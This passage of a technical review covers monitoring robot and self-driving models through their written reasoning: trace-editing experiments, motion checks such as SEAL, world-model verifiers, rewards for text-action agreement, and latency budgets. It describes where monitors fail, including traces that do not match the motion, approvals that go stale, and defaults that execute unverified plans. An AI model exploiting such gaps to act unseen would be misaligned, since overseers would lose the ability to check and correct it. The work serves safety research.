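The car's behaviour suggests it was acting on the text. On the hard clips, TRUST increased the number of statements about braking from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total reduction in speed after such statements nearly tripled. A car that brakes more often might have fewer collisions simply because it is more cautious, but this car also kept closer to the recorded route. Its greatest distance from the route fell from an average of 67.3 metres to 59.6 metres, so caution may not be the whole explanation. However, Karnik and colleagues had picked these clips because the car strayed in them, and it might have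 strayed less on a second try even without corrections.

Best-of-4 achieved about 70% of TRUST's improvement in the accuracy of driving traces, but collisions on the hard clips stayed at 46. Even in a model that acts on its text, much more accurate traces may not prevent any collisions, perhaps because most of the corrected errors were harmless.

### Swapping the names of objects

Two groups tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls robot arms, and got results that seem to conflict. Trinh and colleagues used a program to replace every object name in either the reasoning trace or the instruction with another from a list of 29. They ran 600 attempts per condition in LIBERO-Goal, where the image alone doesn't show which of ten goals to pursue.

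| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The model's own, written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | The trace for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Swapping names in the trace lowered the success rate by 20.8 percentage points, even though the robot still had the right instruction and a clear image. More strikingly, restoring the trace in another condition raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%. The restored trace was the only input that named the right goal, so the model must have used it. Success rose on all ten tasks. It went from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove, but only from zero to 10.0% for putting a wine bottle on a rack.

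Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues registered a prediction that success with the restored trace would be 5 to 15 points below normal. It was 38.0 points below, so they rejected their hypothesis that the trace carries almost all of the information about which object to act on.

The wrong instruction probably accounts for some of the shortfall, but the model may also do badly whenever two texts in its context contradict each other. Inserting text also duplicated the markers around the trace, which could have had an effect. To find out how much of the recovery came from supplying the right trace and how much from removing the wrong one, Trinh and colleagues suggest pairing a wrong instruction with an empty trace.

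They looked more closely at five attempts to turn on the stove with a swapped trace. Two of the traces named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and both times the robot acted on the cream cheese and failed the task. One of these traces ended with "Turn the knob on the cream cheese", and the arm never touched the stove's knob. The other three traces named a basket, a moka pot and milk, none of which were there, and the robot turned on the stove each time. A wrong name might therefore mislead the robot only when it matches something in view, but five attempts at one task are far too few to be sure.

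The shortfall matters more for monitoring than the recovery does. If a user asks for something harmful and the monitor rewrites the trace to describe a harmless goal, the original instruction is still in the model's context. Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that the robot would often fail to pursue the new goal. They scored only whether the robot reached the goal, so the results don't show what it would do instead. Withholding the action chunk would be safer than rewriting the trace.

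### Replacing the trace with gibberish

Karnik and colleagues first compared DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning with its gripper's movements. About 81% of its reasoning traces included a stated intention to grasp or release something. In the action chunk that followed, the gripper's fingers moved at least 2 mm in the stated direction 9.0% of the time and at least 2 mm in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time. They moved less than 2 mm the other 76.1% of the time.

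A gripper may stay still even when the robot is following the text, because a chunk lasts only ten steps and the hand may have to travel to the bowl before it can pick it up. Movement in the opposite direction is harder to reconcile with the text. It was most common when the trace mentioned releasing or opening, after which the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. Some of these cases may still be correct behaviour, because a robot has to close its gripper on a handle to open a drawer. If the keyword search counted "open the drawer" as an intention to release, it would have recorded this as a contradiction.

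TRUST's corrections raised the share of intentions followed to 14.0% and lowered the share contradicted to 10.4%. But the fingers moved about as often as before, and the robot's success rate over 1,509 attempts on LIBERO-Plus went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. The simplest explanation is that the corrected text described the coming motion more accurately without improving the motion.

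Karnik and colleagues then replaced the trace in 100 attempts. They tried a correct trace, traces with one kind of claim reversed, gibberish and no trace. The last column shows how often the edit changed the gripper command.

| Text given to the model | Success | Edited chunks with a different gripper command |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own trace | 86% | – |
| Correct trace | 89% | 19.1% |
| Grasp claims reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
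| Object names changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Action reversed, such as "grasp" to "release" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No trace | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success was statistically significant. Every edit changed a fair number of gripper commands, so the text did have an influence, but the changes had no clear relation to what the text meant. Reversing the action, which should have mattered most, changed the gripper command less often than gibberish did. None of the edits detectably changed how close the gripper came to its target.

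### Why the two experiments disagree

The disagreement is narrower than it looks from the headline numbers. Trinh and colleagues also tried reversing directions and shuffling the sentences, and neither changed overall success by more than four points. That matches Karnik and colleagues' result for spatial claims. The robot has little need to read about where things are or whether its gripper is holding something, because it can see both, but it can't see what the user wants.

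In Karnik and colleagues' test, the robot always had the correct instruction, which already contained the goal, so removing the trace only removed a second copy of that information. The robot depended on its trace to learn the goal only when Trinh and colleagues made the instruction wrong in their recovery experiment. Both results can be true of DeepThinkVLA, because the model can do without its trace when the instruction is correct and still use it when the instruction is wrong.

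The choice of tasks probably helps explain why changing object names under a correct instruction reduced success in one study and not in the other. In an earlier run across all four LIBERO suites, Trinh and colleagues found that swapping names lowered success by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. Replacing every token of the trace at random lowered it by 16.5 points on LIBERO-Goal. Only about a quarter of Karnik and colleagues' full set of attempts were Goal tasks. If their sample of 100 had the same mix, it contained about 26 Goal attempts, and a 20-point drop on those would mean only about five more failures.

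Sample size doesn't fully explain the difference. Trinh and colleagues' swap reduced performance by an average of 8.3 points across the four suites, which is outside Karnik and colleagues' 95% interval for changing object names (a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7). Karnik and colleagues' edits may have been milder, because they changed only claims about object identity and left chunks without such claims unchanged, whereas Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name in every trace. The tasks also differed, because LIBERO-Plus varies the lighting, textures and surrounding objects.

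Running both sets of edits on the same LIBERO-Goal attempts would settle much of this. Until then, the safest reading is that correcting the target object in DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning might redirect the arm, but correcting the description of its gripper, where TRUST improved the text most, probably won't.

### Reasoning that helps mainly during training

Training a robot to reason can be useful even if the text it writes isn't, which could explain why it does just as well with gibberish. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested three explanations for why reasoning improves robot performance. Learning to write the text might teach the model to pick out useful features of the scene, such as where objects are. Having the text in context during training might make the actions easier to learn. Or the extra tokens might give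 the model more computation before it acts.

They built a version of the model to isolate each explanation and tested them on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. The results mostly favour the first:

- A model that learned to write reasoning, but often had to act without it during training, succeeded 89.4% of the time while writing nothing. A model that always wrote its reasoning succeeded 90.8% of the time.
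- Learning to write reasoning first and to act afterwards raised success by 5.4 points over a plain VLA, again without any text at run time.
- Showing the model reasoning during training, without teaching it to write any, added 2.9 points.
- Adding meaningless tokens in place of reasoning reduced success by 3.8 points on average, so extra computation doesn't explain the benefit.

DeepThinkVLA's success without a trace fits this pattern, and is more surprising because it normally writes one before every chunk.

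The text was more useful on a real robot. In tests based on BridgeData V2, a much more varied collection of robot tasks, the model that always wrote its reasoning did best. A model that could act with or without writing its reasoning also did better when it wrote. Without the text, it more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning in LIBERO-90 varies so little for a given task that the model can memorize it.

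If they are right, simulated benchmarks may underestimate how much the text affects a robot in a varied, unfamiliar home. That would be good news for monitoring, but it needs a direct test, because a model can perform better with its text and still respond unpredictably to corrections. The results also give developers a reason to turn the text off in robots that do a narrow set of tasks, since the robots would lose little performance, but this would leave a monitor with nothing to read.

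### Plans that include positions

The form of the plan also seems to affect how closely a robot follows it. In *TRAP*, a paper mainly about attacks with printed patterns, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave robots a plan for one task and an instruction for another, such as a plan for picking up an apple and an instruction to pick up a knife.

When the plan and the instruction conflicted, one of their models, GraspVLA, followed the plan in 94.2% of trials and the instruction in none. It succeeded just as often when the two matched. When they hid the instruction after the model had produced its plan, it still succeeded 92.6% of the time. But GraspVLA's plan consists of boxes around the target in the camera images and a pose for the gripper to take when grasping it, rather than a sentence. That is nearly all the information a robot needs if it only picks things up.

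InstructVLA, which writes its plan as a list of subtasks in words, followed its plan much less than GraspVLA did. Huang and colleagues scored each movement from −1, if it resembled the movement for the instruction, to 1, if it resembled the movement for the plan. InstructVLA averaged about 0.05, and GraspVLA averaged 0.53. The comparison covers only a few models, which differ in many other ways, so it can't prove that positions steer a robot better than words. The idea is plausible, though, because many different movements fit "pick up the apple" and far fewer fit a particular gripper pose.

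The best evidence that people can correct a robot arm through its text comes from Zawalski and colleagues, whose reasoning traces combine words with positions. They chose tasks on which their robot succeeded only 32% of the time, such as picking up an unfamiliar object. Success rose to 80% when a person could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT then rewrote the trace to take the remark into account, and the robot acted on the new version for five steps.

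The person could choose the best moment to interrupt and supply information the model lacked, so an automatic monitor might do worse. But OpenVLA and RT-2-X, which don't write traces, gained less from the same kind of help given through their instructions. This suggests that the improvement came partly from putting the correction in the trace, not just from the human's advice.

DeepThinkVLA's traces are vaguer than Zawalski and colleagues' about where things are and which way the arm should move next. This may be why their robot responded so well to corrections and DeepThinkVLA's didn't, although nobody has compared the two formats in otherwise identical models. If so, developers could make a robot easier to correct by including positions and directions in its trace, but the robot would have to write more before each movement.

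## Checking the planned motion against the written plan

A robot can write a sensible plan and then do something else, so a monitor can also run a motion check, which tests whether the robot's next motion matches the plan in its trace.

For a car, comparing the planned motion with the written plan is fairly direct. The planned path is a list of future positions, so a short program can work out whether the car will slow down or change lanes. A robot arm's commands are harder to interpret. The monitor can't tell from seventy numbers for the hand and gripper whether the hand will close on a can of soup or the box next to it, because that depends on where things are on the table. The monitor first has to predict what the motion would do.

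### Trying out ten motions

Wu and colleagues built a motion check called SEAL for the robot model in *Do What You Say*, which decides for itself when to switch between writing and acting. SEAL steps in once the model has written its next step:

1. The model generates ten candidate motions for that step. They differ because the model samples them at random.
2. A simulator carries out each candidate in its own copy of the scene. This happens while the model is still generating the candidate, because the model needs a new picture to choose each further run of commands.
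3. GPT-4o receives the written step, a picture from the start of the task, and two pictures of the scene after the candidate motion. It judges whether the motion achieved the step. The robot executes the first candidate that passes.

In Wu and colleagues' example, the user wants the alphabet soup and the butter in the basket, and the model correctly writes that it needs to pick up the soup. But in one candidate motion, the gripper closes on the cream cheese. A plan screen would miss this error because the text is fine. The final picture, however, shows the gripper holding a box, and the soup is in a can. GPT-4o is prompted to pay attention to this difference in shape, so it should reject the candidate. If another candidate lifts the can, the robot performs that one instead.

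Wu and colleagues tested SEAL on LIBERO-10 (also called LIBERO-Long), on four altered versions of it, and on new combinations of familiar skills, such as putting into the basket two items that the model had never handled in the same task. They ran 50 trials per task. The table shows success rates for models trained on their largest dataset.

| Test | Plain VLA | Reasoning VLA | Reasoning VLA with SEAL |
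|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects swapped or added | 84% | 91% | 98% |
| New camera angle and background | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of skills | 16% | 38% | 53% |

On familiar tasks, SEAL reached 94% to 97% with all three training datasets. With ten candidates, it delayed each step by an average of 347 milliseconds.

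The improvements are large, but they depend on the model producing at least one good candidate. If each candidate works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten works is

$$1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

This is 65% when p is 10%, but less than 10% when p is 1%. The results on new combinations fit this pattern. SEAL raised success from 30% to 82% for putting the cream cheese and tomato sauce in the basket, but only from 0% to 4% for the milk and butter. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on their smallest dataset, it succeeded on 16% of trials of new combinations with SEAL and 18% without it.

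SEAL's predictions were also exact in these tests, because Wu and colleagues tested the robot in the same simulator that predicted the outcomes. Once a candidate motion passed, they set all ten copies of the scene to that motion's end state. In effect, the robot could try up to ten motions and keep the first one that GPT-4o approved. A real robot can't undo a failed attempt, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of a real robot's performance.

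### What the judge can miss

GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object. Wu and colleagues suspect that its training included few pictures taken from a robot's wrist. It also did worse when one object hid another. The success rates show only indirectly how often GPT-4o caught a bad motion.

Trying several candidates makes the judge's mistakes more costly in difficult scenes. Let p again be the share of candidates that achieve the step, d the judge's detection rate and f its false alarm rate. If its mistakes are independent, the share of approved motions that are wrong is

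$$\frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{(1-p)(1-d) + p(1-f)}$$

A hypothetical judge might catch 95% of bad motions and wrongly reject 5% of good ones. If 90% of the candidate motions are good, fewer than 1% of those it approves are wrong. If only 10% are good, about 32% of those it approves are wrong, because there are nine bad candidates for every good one. The judge's approval is therefore least reliable in unfamiliar scenes, where good candidates are rarer and the robot most needs a monitor.

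SEAL also checks only the end of a motion, because Wu and colleagues left out the pictures in between to save time. If a robot carries a bowl of soup over a laptop and sets it down in the right place, the last picture looks the same as it would if the robot had gone around the laptop. A safety monitor would need to check the whole movement, including how fast the arm moves and what it passes over.

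A safety monitor would also need to be able to reject every candidate. SEAL executes the candidate with the highest score, even when all ten score zero. Wu and colleagues designed SEAL to complete more tasks, and for that purpose a doubtful attempt may be better than none, but it would be safer to stop when the robot is near a person.

### Dangerous plans

A motion check enforces the written plan even when the plan is harmful. Suppose the plan is to put a phone in a bowl of water. Without SEAL, a clumsy motion might drop the phone on the table. SEAL would discard that motion and choose one that gets the phone into the water. It would presumably make the robot more reliable at carrying out this plan, as it does with groceries.

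A motion check makes a safe plan safer, but it also makes a dangerous plan more likely to succeed. It makes plan screening more useful but can't replace it.

A motion check can't replace a scene check either. When Alpamayo 1.5 mistook the straight-ahead light for its own and wrote that it would accelerate, an accelerating path would have passed a motion check. Foutter and colleagues therefore argue that methods like SEAL cover only one of the steps from image to action.

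### Predicting outcomes on a real robot

For real robots, Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator with either a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the robot's workspace, or a learned world model, which is a neural network that predicts the result of an action. *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), an earlier paper by SEAL's lead author, used a world model in this way. A vision-language model described the predicted outcomes in words and picked the best one.

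Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, tested a more cautious version on a real Franka arm. The arm had to put a cup in one of two bins or insert a table leg into one of two holes. A world model predicted the outcomes of ten candidate motions, and a Gemini model described each in words. Another Gemini model then estimated the probability P(y) that each option y was the right one, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The robot kept every option above a cutoff λ:

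$$C = \{\, y : P(y) \ge \lambda \,\}$$

If C contained a single motion, the robot executed it. If C contained several options, the robot asked the user to clarify, and if it contained only "none of the above", the robot asked a person to correct its motion.

To set λ, Yuan and colleagues labelled the correct options in 80 example cases and chose a cutoff that should keep all the correct options at least 85% of the time. This guarantee depends on new cases resembling the examples and on the descriptions matching what would really happen, so it doesn't cover errors in the world model. 85% is also a low target for preventing injuries.

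On the cup task, an earlier method without the cutoff raised success by 45 percentage points when the instruction was clear but by only 15 when it was ambiguous. Asking the user added about 15 more points, or three of 20 trials. The judge compared outcomes with the user's instruction because the underlying robot model didn't write a plan. The same design could compare outcomes with a written step instead.

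*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) also used a learned world model on a real arm, but to check sequences of named skills, such as placing the red block to the left of the blue one. GPT-4o proposed three plans, the world model predicted the result of each, and a separate network scored whether each result met the user's goal. The robot completed 83.3% of 60 attempts, compared with 53.3% when it simply followed GPT-4o's first plan.

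Better plans can't explain most of that difference. GPT-4o's first plan was already correct in 93.3% of attempts, so checking plans could have added at most about seven of the 30 percentage points. Most failures were errors in grasping or placing, which the system didn't check. A test on 42 real scenes gives stronger evidence that the checking works. Working directly from the camera image, the world model and scoring network ranked a correct plan first in 71.4% of scenes, compared with about 6% for guessing. They did so in 97.6% when they worked from a digital twin fitted to the image.

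Like SEAL, Verify2Act has a default that would be wrong for a safety monitor. If no plan passes after two rounds of replanning, the robot executes an unverified one. This never happened with Eze and Crick's own world model. With an older model, 38% of the executed plans were unverified, and they succeeded slightly more often than the verified plans (67% against 59%), so the check was almost useless for identifying plans that would succeed.

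### World models that expect success

Robot training data consists mostly of successful demonstrations, so a world model can learn to predict success whatever the robot does. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether world models predict failure when motor commands are altered so that the robot should fail, for example by gripping too weakly or letting go too early.

The six models that take motor commands as input predicted failure in only 12.8% to 48.7% of the cases where it occurred. A motion check that relied on one of these models would miss most such failures even with a perfect judge, because the judge would usually see a predicted success instead. DreamDojo-2B, which scored highest, also showed the task completed in only 14% of cases when the commands were good. Further training on one robot's data raised that figure to 92% but lowered the share of failures it predicted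 from 48.7% to 23.1%. Larger models were no better at predicting failure.

Yang and colleagues recommend training on failures as well as successes. Yuan and colleagues trained their world model on 100 demonstrations and 250 of the robot's own attempts, which presumably included some failures. A second check on the prediction might also help. In *EVO-WAM* (2026), a vision-language model evaluates a predicted video, and another model then infers which commands would produce the movement shown. If these differ from the robot's actual commands, the video is poor evidence of what the robot will do. In *When to Trust Imagination* (2026), a verifier compares the prediction with a new camera image partway through the motion and decides whether the robot should continue. This can catch the world model's mistakes, but only after the arm has started moving.

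A monitor can also check a motion without predicting its outcome. Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, had a vision-language model draw a path for the gripper on the first camera image. Their program then chose whichever of five candidate motions stayed closest to that path. Unlike a comparison of final pictures, a drawn path can require the gripper to go around a laptop. But the path stays fixed for the whole task and covers only the gripper, so this method wouldn't detect that the soup had slipped or that someone had moved the bowl.

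### Rewarding agreement during training

Developers can also train a model so that its text and motion disagree less often. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a simple reward. A program converts the car's planned path into basic actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behaviour from the trace. The reward is 1 if both the speed and the steering match, and 0 if either doesn't match or the program can't interpret the text.

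NVIDIA tested the reward on a small version of the model with 0.5 billion parameters, adding one reward at a time:

| Training | Reasoning grade (out of 5) | Agreement between text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reward for agreement added | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reward for safe paths added | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

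Rewarding only the quality of the reasoning made the text look better but made it a worse guide to what the car would do, which is bad for monitoring. Rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the planned motion more than reversed this loss, but it didn't reduce close encounters with other road users. Those fell substantially only when NVIDIA also rewarded safe paths.

The same program could run in the car as a motion check without a world model. But it would probably find few mismatches in a model trained to satisfy it, and any remaining mismatches would tend to be ones its rules can't detect.

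For robot arms, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, made the trace itself easier to check. Their model, CoRAct, writes numbers for how far the hand should move and turn, whether the gripper should open or close, and where the gripper should end up in the image. During training, the model generates eight candidate motions for each trace. One reward measures how closely each motion follows the written movement. The other uses a world model to predict the next image and measures the distance d, in pixels, between the gripper's predicted position and the written one:

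$$R = e^{-d/\tau}$$

The constant τ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. Training favours the candidates that score well on both, so the finished model needs to generate only one motion at a time.

The two rewards raised agreement between the written gripper state and the actual command from 69.8% to 91.8%, and cut the average position error from 0.40 to 0.17 cm. Task success rose less, from 47.5% to 51.8% on one simulated benchmark and from 73.5% to 75.5% on another. CoRAct also did better than three other models on three real-robot tasks, although in those tests it filled in the numbers with a faster method instead of writing them token by token.

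CoRAct's most useful result for monitoring is that the alignment training raised success rates when GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the trace. The rate rose from 52% to 66% on a simulated flower-arranging task and from 40% to 52% on a task with chemistry tubes. A monitor that rewrites the trace is therefore likely to have more influence over a model trained this way.

A trace that lists small movements, such as moving the hand two centimetres left and closing the gripper, is easy to compare with the motion, but it doesn't show that the object is a knife or that the robot is about to hand it to a child. Zhang and colleagues leave goals and longer plans to future work. A monitor would need text describing both the small movements and the robot's goals and plans, and a way to check that the movements together carry out the stated plan.

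## The time available before the robot moves

Writing a trace takes time, and so does checking it. The more detailed plans that would help a monitor also take longer to write.

### The time budget

Suppose a robot carries out one action chunk while its model prepares the next. The model takes T_write to process a new camera image and write a trace, and the monitor takes T_check to judge it. If the monitor approves the trace, the model needs T_move to compute the motion. If it doesn't, the robot needs T_stop to come to a halt. The robot can keep moving without a pause, and still stop in time, only if all of this fits into the duration of the current chunk:

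$$T_{\text{write}} + T_{\text{check}} + \max(T_{\text{move}}, T_{\text{stop}}) \le T_{\text{chunk}}$$

If the left side is larger, the robot must wait out the difference or move without a verdict. A monitor such as TRUST, which scores each token as the model writes it, can finish almost as soon as the trace does, but a judge that needs the whole trace can't start until the model finishes writing.

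An arm that executes ten-step chunks at 20 commands a second finishes each chunk in 0.5 seconds. Stopping between chunks is easy, because the arm can usually hold its position. But when TRUST steered DeepThinkVLA's traces, Karnik and colleagues measured 4.4 seconds per chunk on a data-centre GPU, nearly nine times as long as the chunk itself lasts. In an attempt of 300 commands, which is 15 seconds of motion, the arm would stand still for more than two minutes. That might be tolerable in an empty kitchen, but if people are around, the scene can change a good deal in the 4.4 seconds between the camera image and the movement. Simulated benchmarks such as LIBERO usually hide this problem, because the simulation pauses while the model writes.

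A car can't stand still in traffic while it thinks. With TRUST steering its text, Alpamayo 1.5 took 2.27 seconds per step, and a car travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h) covers about 34 metres in that time. The budget above is not the problem here, since each planned path covers 6.4 seconds. The trouble is that an obstacle may require a response much sooner. If d is the distance to the obstacle, v the car's speed and b its deceleration under braking, the car stops in time only if

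$$v\,(T_{\text{write}} + T_{\text{check}} + T_{\text{move}}) + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d$$

Hard braking at 7 m/s² adds 16 metres, for a total of 50. This assumes that the obstacle is already in the image when the step begins. If it appears just afterwards, and the model finishes one step before starting the next, the car can travel another 34 metres before the next step begins.

### Measured costs

About 15 of those 34 metres come from steering. Karnik and colleagues report that steering adds roughly 81% to Alpamayo 1.5's inference time, which implies about 1.26 seconds per step without it. Steering is slow because TRUST has to score ten candidate tokens before the model can continue. If TRUST only monitors, it doesn't have to score candidates, but it still has to process the images and text. The driving version of TRUST has four billion parameters, so it would probably need its own hardware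 to keep up.

SEAL's average delay of 347 milliseconds would use up more than two thirds of a half-second chunk. However, SEAL runs once per written step, and a step can cover several chunks.

Even without a monitor, writing out the reasoning can take up most of the available time. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) cites speeds of 0.3 to 0.5 decisions a second for models that write out their reasoning, compared with 3 to 4 for the same architecture without it. The paper attributes these figures to Chen and colleagues, whose own introduction gives a smaller gap, with 1 to 1.2 decisions a second with reasoning and at least 3.5 without.

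Newer and smaller models are much faster. Lu and colleagues timed their own models on an H100, the same type of GPU that Karnik and colleagues used for Alpamayo. Their arm model took 495 milliseconds to write its reasoning and produce an action chunk, including 348 for the text. Their driving model took 269 milliseconds, including 142 for the text. At 15 metres a second, the car would travel 4 metres in that time instead of 34. Written reasoning is therefore not always too slow for driving, although these figures don't include the time the monitor takes.

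Robots also need commands much more often than any model can write sentences. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaST0*, timed several arm models on a consumer GPU without action chunks. OpenVLA made 6.3 decisions a second, and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, made 13.8. According to *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Helix, a humanoid system from the company Figure, runs its vision-language model 7 to 9 times a second and a much smaller controller 200 times a second, which leaves 5 milliseconds per command. At such speeds, one trace has to cover many commands, and the monitor's verdict has to stay valid for all of them.

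### Reusing earlier text

A robot can save time by not rewriting reasoning that hasn't changed. In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked with the embodied chain-of-thought model of Zawalski and colleagues, which writes a long trace before every action. In 1,110 recorded episodes, they found that on average only 8.4% of the plan changed from one time step to the next.

Fast ECoT therefore treats each part of the trace as a separate job, and the model writes the plan, the subtask, the next movement and the action at the same time. Each job uses the previous trace's version of the parts that precede it, so none has to wait for the others. An asynchronous version lets the robot act as soon as the action is ready, while the model updates the text in the background.

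| | Time per action, simulation | Success | Time per action, real arm | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4,997 ms | 70.3% | 5,556 ms | 64.0% |
| Fast ECoT | 2,156 ms | 80.0% | 2,479 ms | 63.3% |
| Fast ECoT, asynchronous | 686 ms | 77.5% | 716 ms | 70.0% |

The robot's task success fell little or not at all. But Duan and colleagues did not use action chunks, so 686 milliseconds is the time for a single command, and even the fastest version produced only about 1.5 commands a second.

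They also tested whether the faster versions still relied on their text. They cut the trace off after part i, made the model act immediately, and compared that action, Aᵢ, with the action A it chose after the full trace:

$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

A large distance suggests that the text after part i influenced the action. The parallel version scored about the same as the original for most parts of the trace, but the asynchronous version generally scored lower. Duan and colleagues suspect this is because its text lags too far behind its actions. The measure doesn't show whether the text moves the action in the right direction. Still, a lower score suggests that the text has less influence on the action, which makes it a weaker basis for a monitor to predict or correct that action.

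Fast ECoT also makes it easy for a monitor to check the wrong text. In the parallel version, the model chooses its action from the current image and the previous step's trace, so a monitor that reads the new trace is checking text the model didn't use. Reading the previous trace instead has the advantage of giving the monitor about two seconds before the action is ready. In the asynchronous version, the stored trace mixes older and newer parts, so the monitor would need an exact copy of what the model read when it chose the action.

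### Slow reasoning beside fast control

Most fast robots avoid pauses by computing the next chunk of actions while they carry out the current one. The drawback, described in *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), is that the robot and its surroundings change before the new chunk begins. If the model starts from a picture taken at time t and needs a time Δ to produce K actions, it plans them for the interval from t to t + K, but the robot executes them from t + Δ to t + Δ + K.

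VLASH corrects for the robot's own movement during the delay, but it can't predict how the rest of the scene will change. The robot's commands during the delay are already known, so a program can work out where the arm will be when the new actions begin, and the model plans from that position. Tang and colleagues cut the robot's reaction time by a factor of up to 11.8 compared with pausing while the model computes, and their arm could play ping-pong rallies with a person. A monitor that holds back each chunk until it has finished checking makes the delay Δ longer, so the robot's actions become more out of date even when the monitor approves them.

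Other designs split the model into a slow half and a fast half. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Acting While Understanding*, did this to an existing VLA, UniVLA. The slow half processes the images and the instruction and stores the result. The fast half combines the stored result with the robot's current position and its recent actions. After the split, the model could produce actions 35.6 times a second, up from 3.4, which is enough for a robot that needs 20 commands a second. Yan and colleagues trained the fast half on stored results up to about a second old. Across six tasks on real arms, with ten trials each, success rose from 78.3% to 93.3%.

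In Yan and colleagues' design, the stored result is a set of numbers. In *Guide, Think, Act* (Ling, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a slow half writes a trace with the subtasks, the targets' positions and a rough path for the hand. A fast half then acts on the latest stored reasoning and new camera images.

Besides the age of the text, this arrangement creates two difficulties for a monitor. Only the fast half receives images from the camera on the robot's wrist, so something visible only from the wrist can affect the motion but can't appear in the trace. The motion also depends, as in Alpamayo-R1, on the numbers the model computed while writing, not on the words, so a monitor that corrects the text has to run the slow half again, which takes more time.

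### Text that was true when the monitor approved it

A monitor can judge a trace correctly and still approve a dangerous motion. Suppose a kitchen robot with a slow and a fast half is carrying a hot pan:

- At 0 seconds, the slow half takes a picture and starts writing. The trace says that the path to the right is clear and that the robot should move the pan to the right.
- At 0.8 seconds, the monitor compares the trace with that picture and approves it.
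- At 1.2 seconds, someone reaches in from the right. The fast half gets a new picture and swings the pan to the left, where a child is standing.

The trace was accurate and the plan was reasonable when the model wrote it. The fast half produced the dangerous movement in response to the later picture, which no text described. If it had not used that picture, the robot would have followed the approved text and hit the person's arm.

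Leap-VLA shows how much old information can lower a robot's success rate. Yang and colleagues tested a model that succeeded on 97.5% of LIBERO-Spatial attempts when its slow half updated every 0.2 seconds. With updates every two seconds, success fell to 61.4%. They then trained the model on outdated information, gave the fast half the information's age, and greyed out more of the old image as it aged. Success with two-second updates recovered to 95.5%.

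The outdated information in this test was the model's stored processing of the image and the instruction, not a written trace, but a stored trace would presumably cause similar trouble. To fix this, Yang and colleagues train the fast half to rely on new images when they conflict with what it has stored. That makes the robot more reliable, but it could create a problem for a monitor. If the stored information included a corrected trace, the correction would probably lose influence as it aged.

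Leap-VLA records the age of the stored information every time it plans an action, and a monitor could use this age to decide when an approval expires. With two-second updates, the information was up to 1.5 seconds old, long enough for someone walking at 1.4 metres a second to move about 2 metres. How long an approval should last depends on how quickly the situation described in the text can change. The stove is unlikely to move all day, but "nobody is near the pan" may be out of date in less than a second.

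### Checking once per subtask

Instructions go out of date more slowly than descriptions of the scene, so a monitor can check them less often. On RMBench, one of Lu and colleagues' simulated benchmarks, the model took 66 to 120 milliseconds to write each subtask, and the arm took 7 to 11 seconds to carry it out. If the planner writes the next subtask while the arm carries out the current one, as Gemini Robotics ER 2 can, even a large model in the cloud has several seconds to judge the next subtask.

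This is the easiest way to do a thorough check in the time available, and it suits dangers that are evident from the instruction, such as putting a phone in water. It doesn't cover changes that happen during the 7 to 11 seconds. LEASH's commit gate can catch some of those, but it relies on new camera images, not the robot's text.

### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Developers can also avoid the delay by removing the text. LaST0, a robot-arm model built by Liu and colleagues, uses latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps are lists of numbers. Before it acts, it predicts the scene at four future moments. Each prediction has three vectors, which represent the camera image, the three-dimensional shape of the scene and the robot's position. During training, the model learns to match vectors computed from what happened next in the demonstrations. Twelve vectors take far less time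 to produce than a paragraph or a picture, and the model computes them only once for every four actions.

The table gives Liu and colleagues' results on ten simulated tasks:

| Model | Intermediate reasoning | Decisions a second | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 6.3 | 40% |
| π0.5 | None | 13.8 | 65% |
| CoT-VLA | Predicted images | 1.1 | 66% |
| LaST0 | Latent | 15.4 | 82% |

LaST0 was 14 times as fast as CoT-VLA, but CoT-VLA generates pictures of the future instead of sentences, so the comparison doesn't show how much written reasoning slows a robot. The latent reasoning seemed to help, since LaST0's success rate fell to 68% without it. On six tasks with real Franka arms, LaST0 succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 59% for π0.5 and 50% for CoT-VLA.

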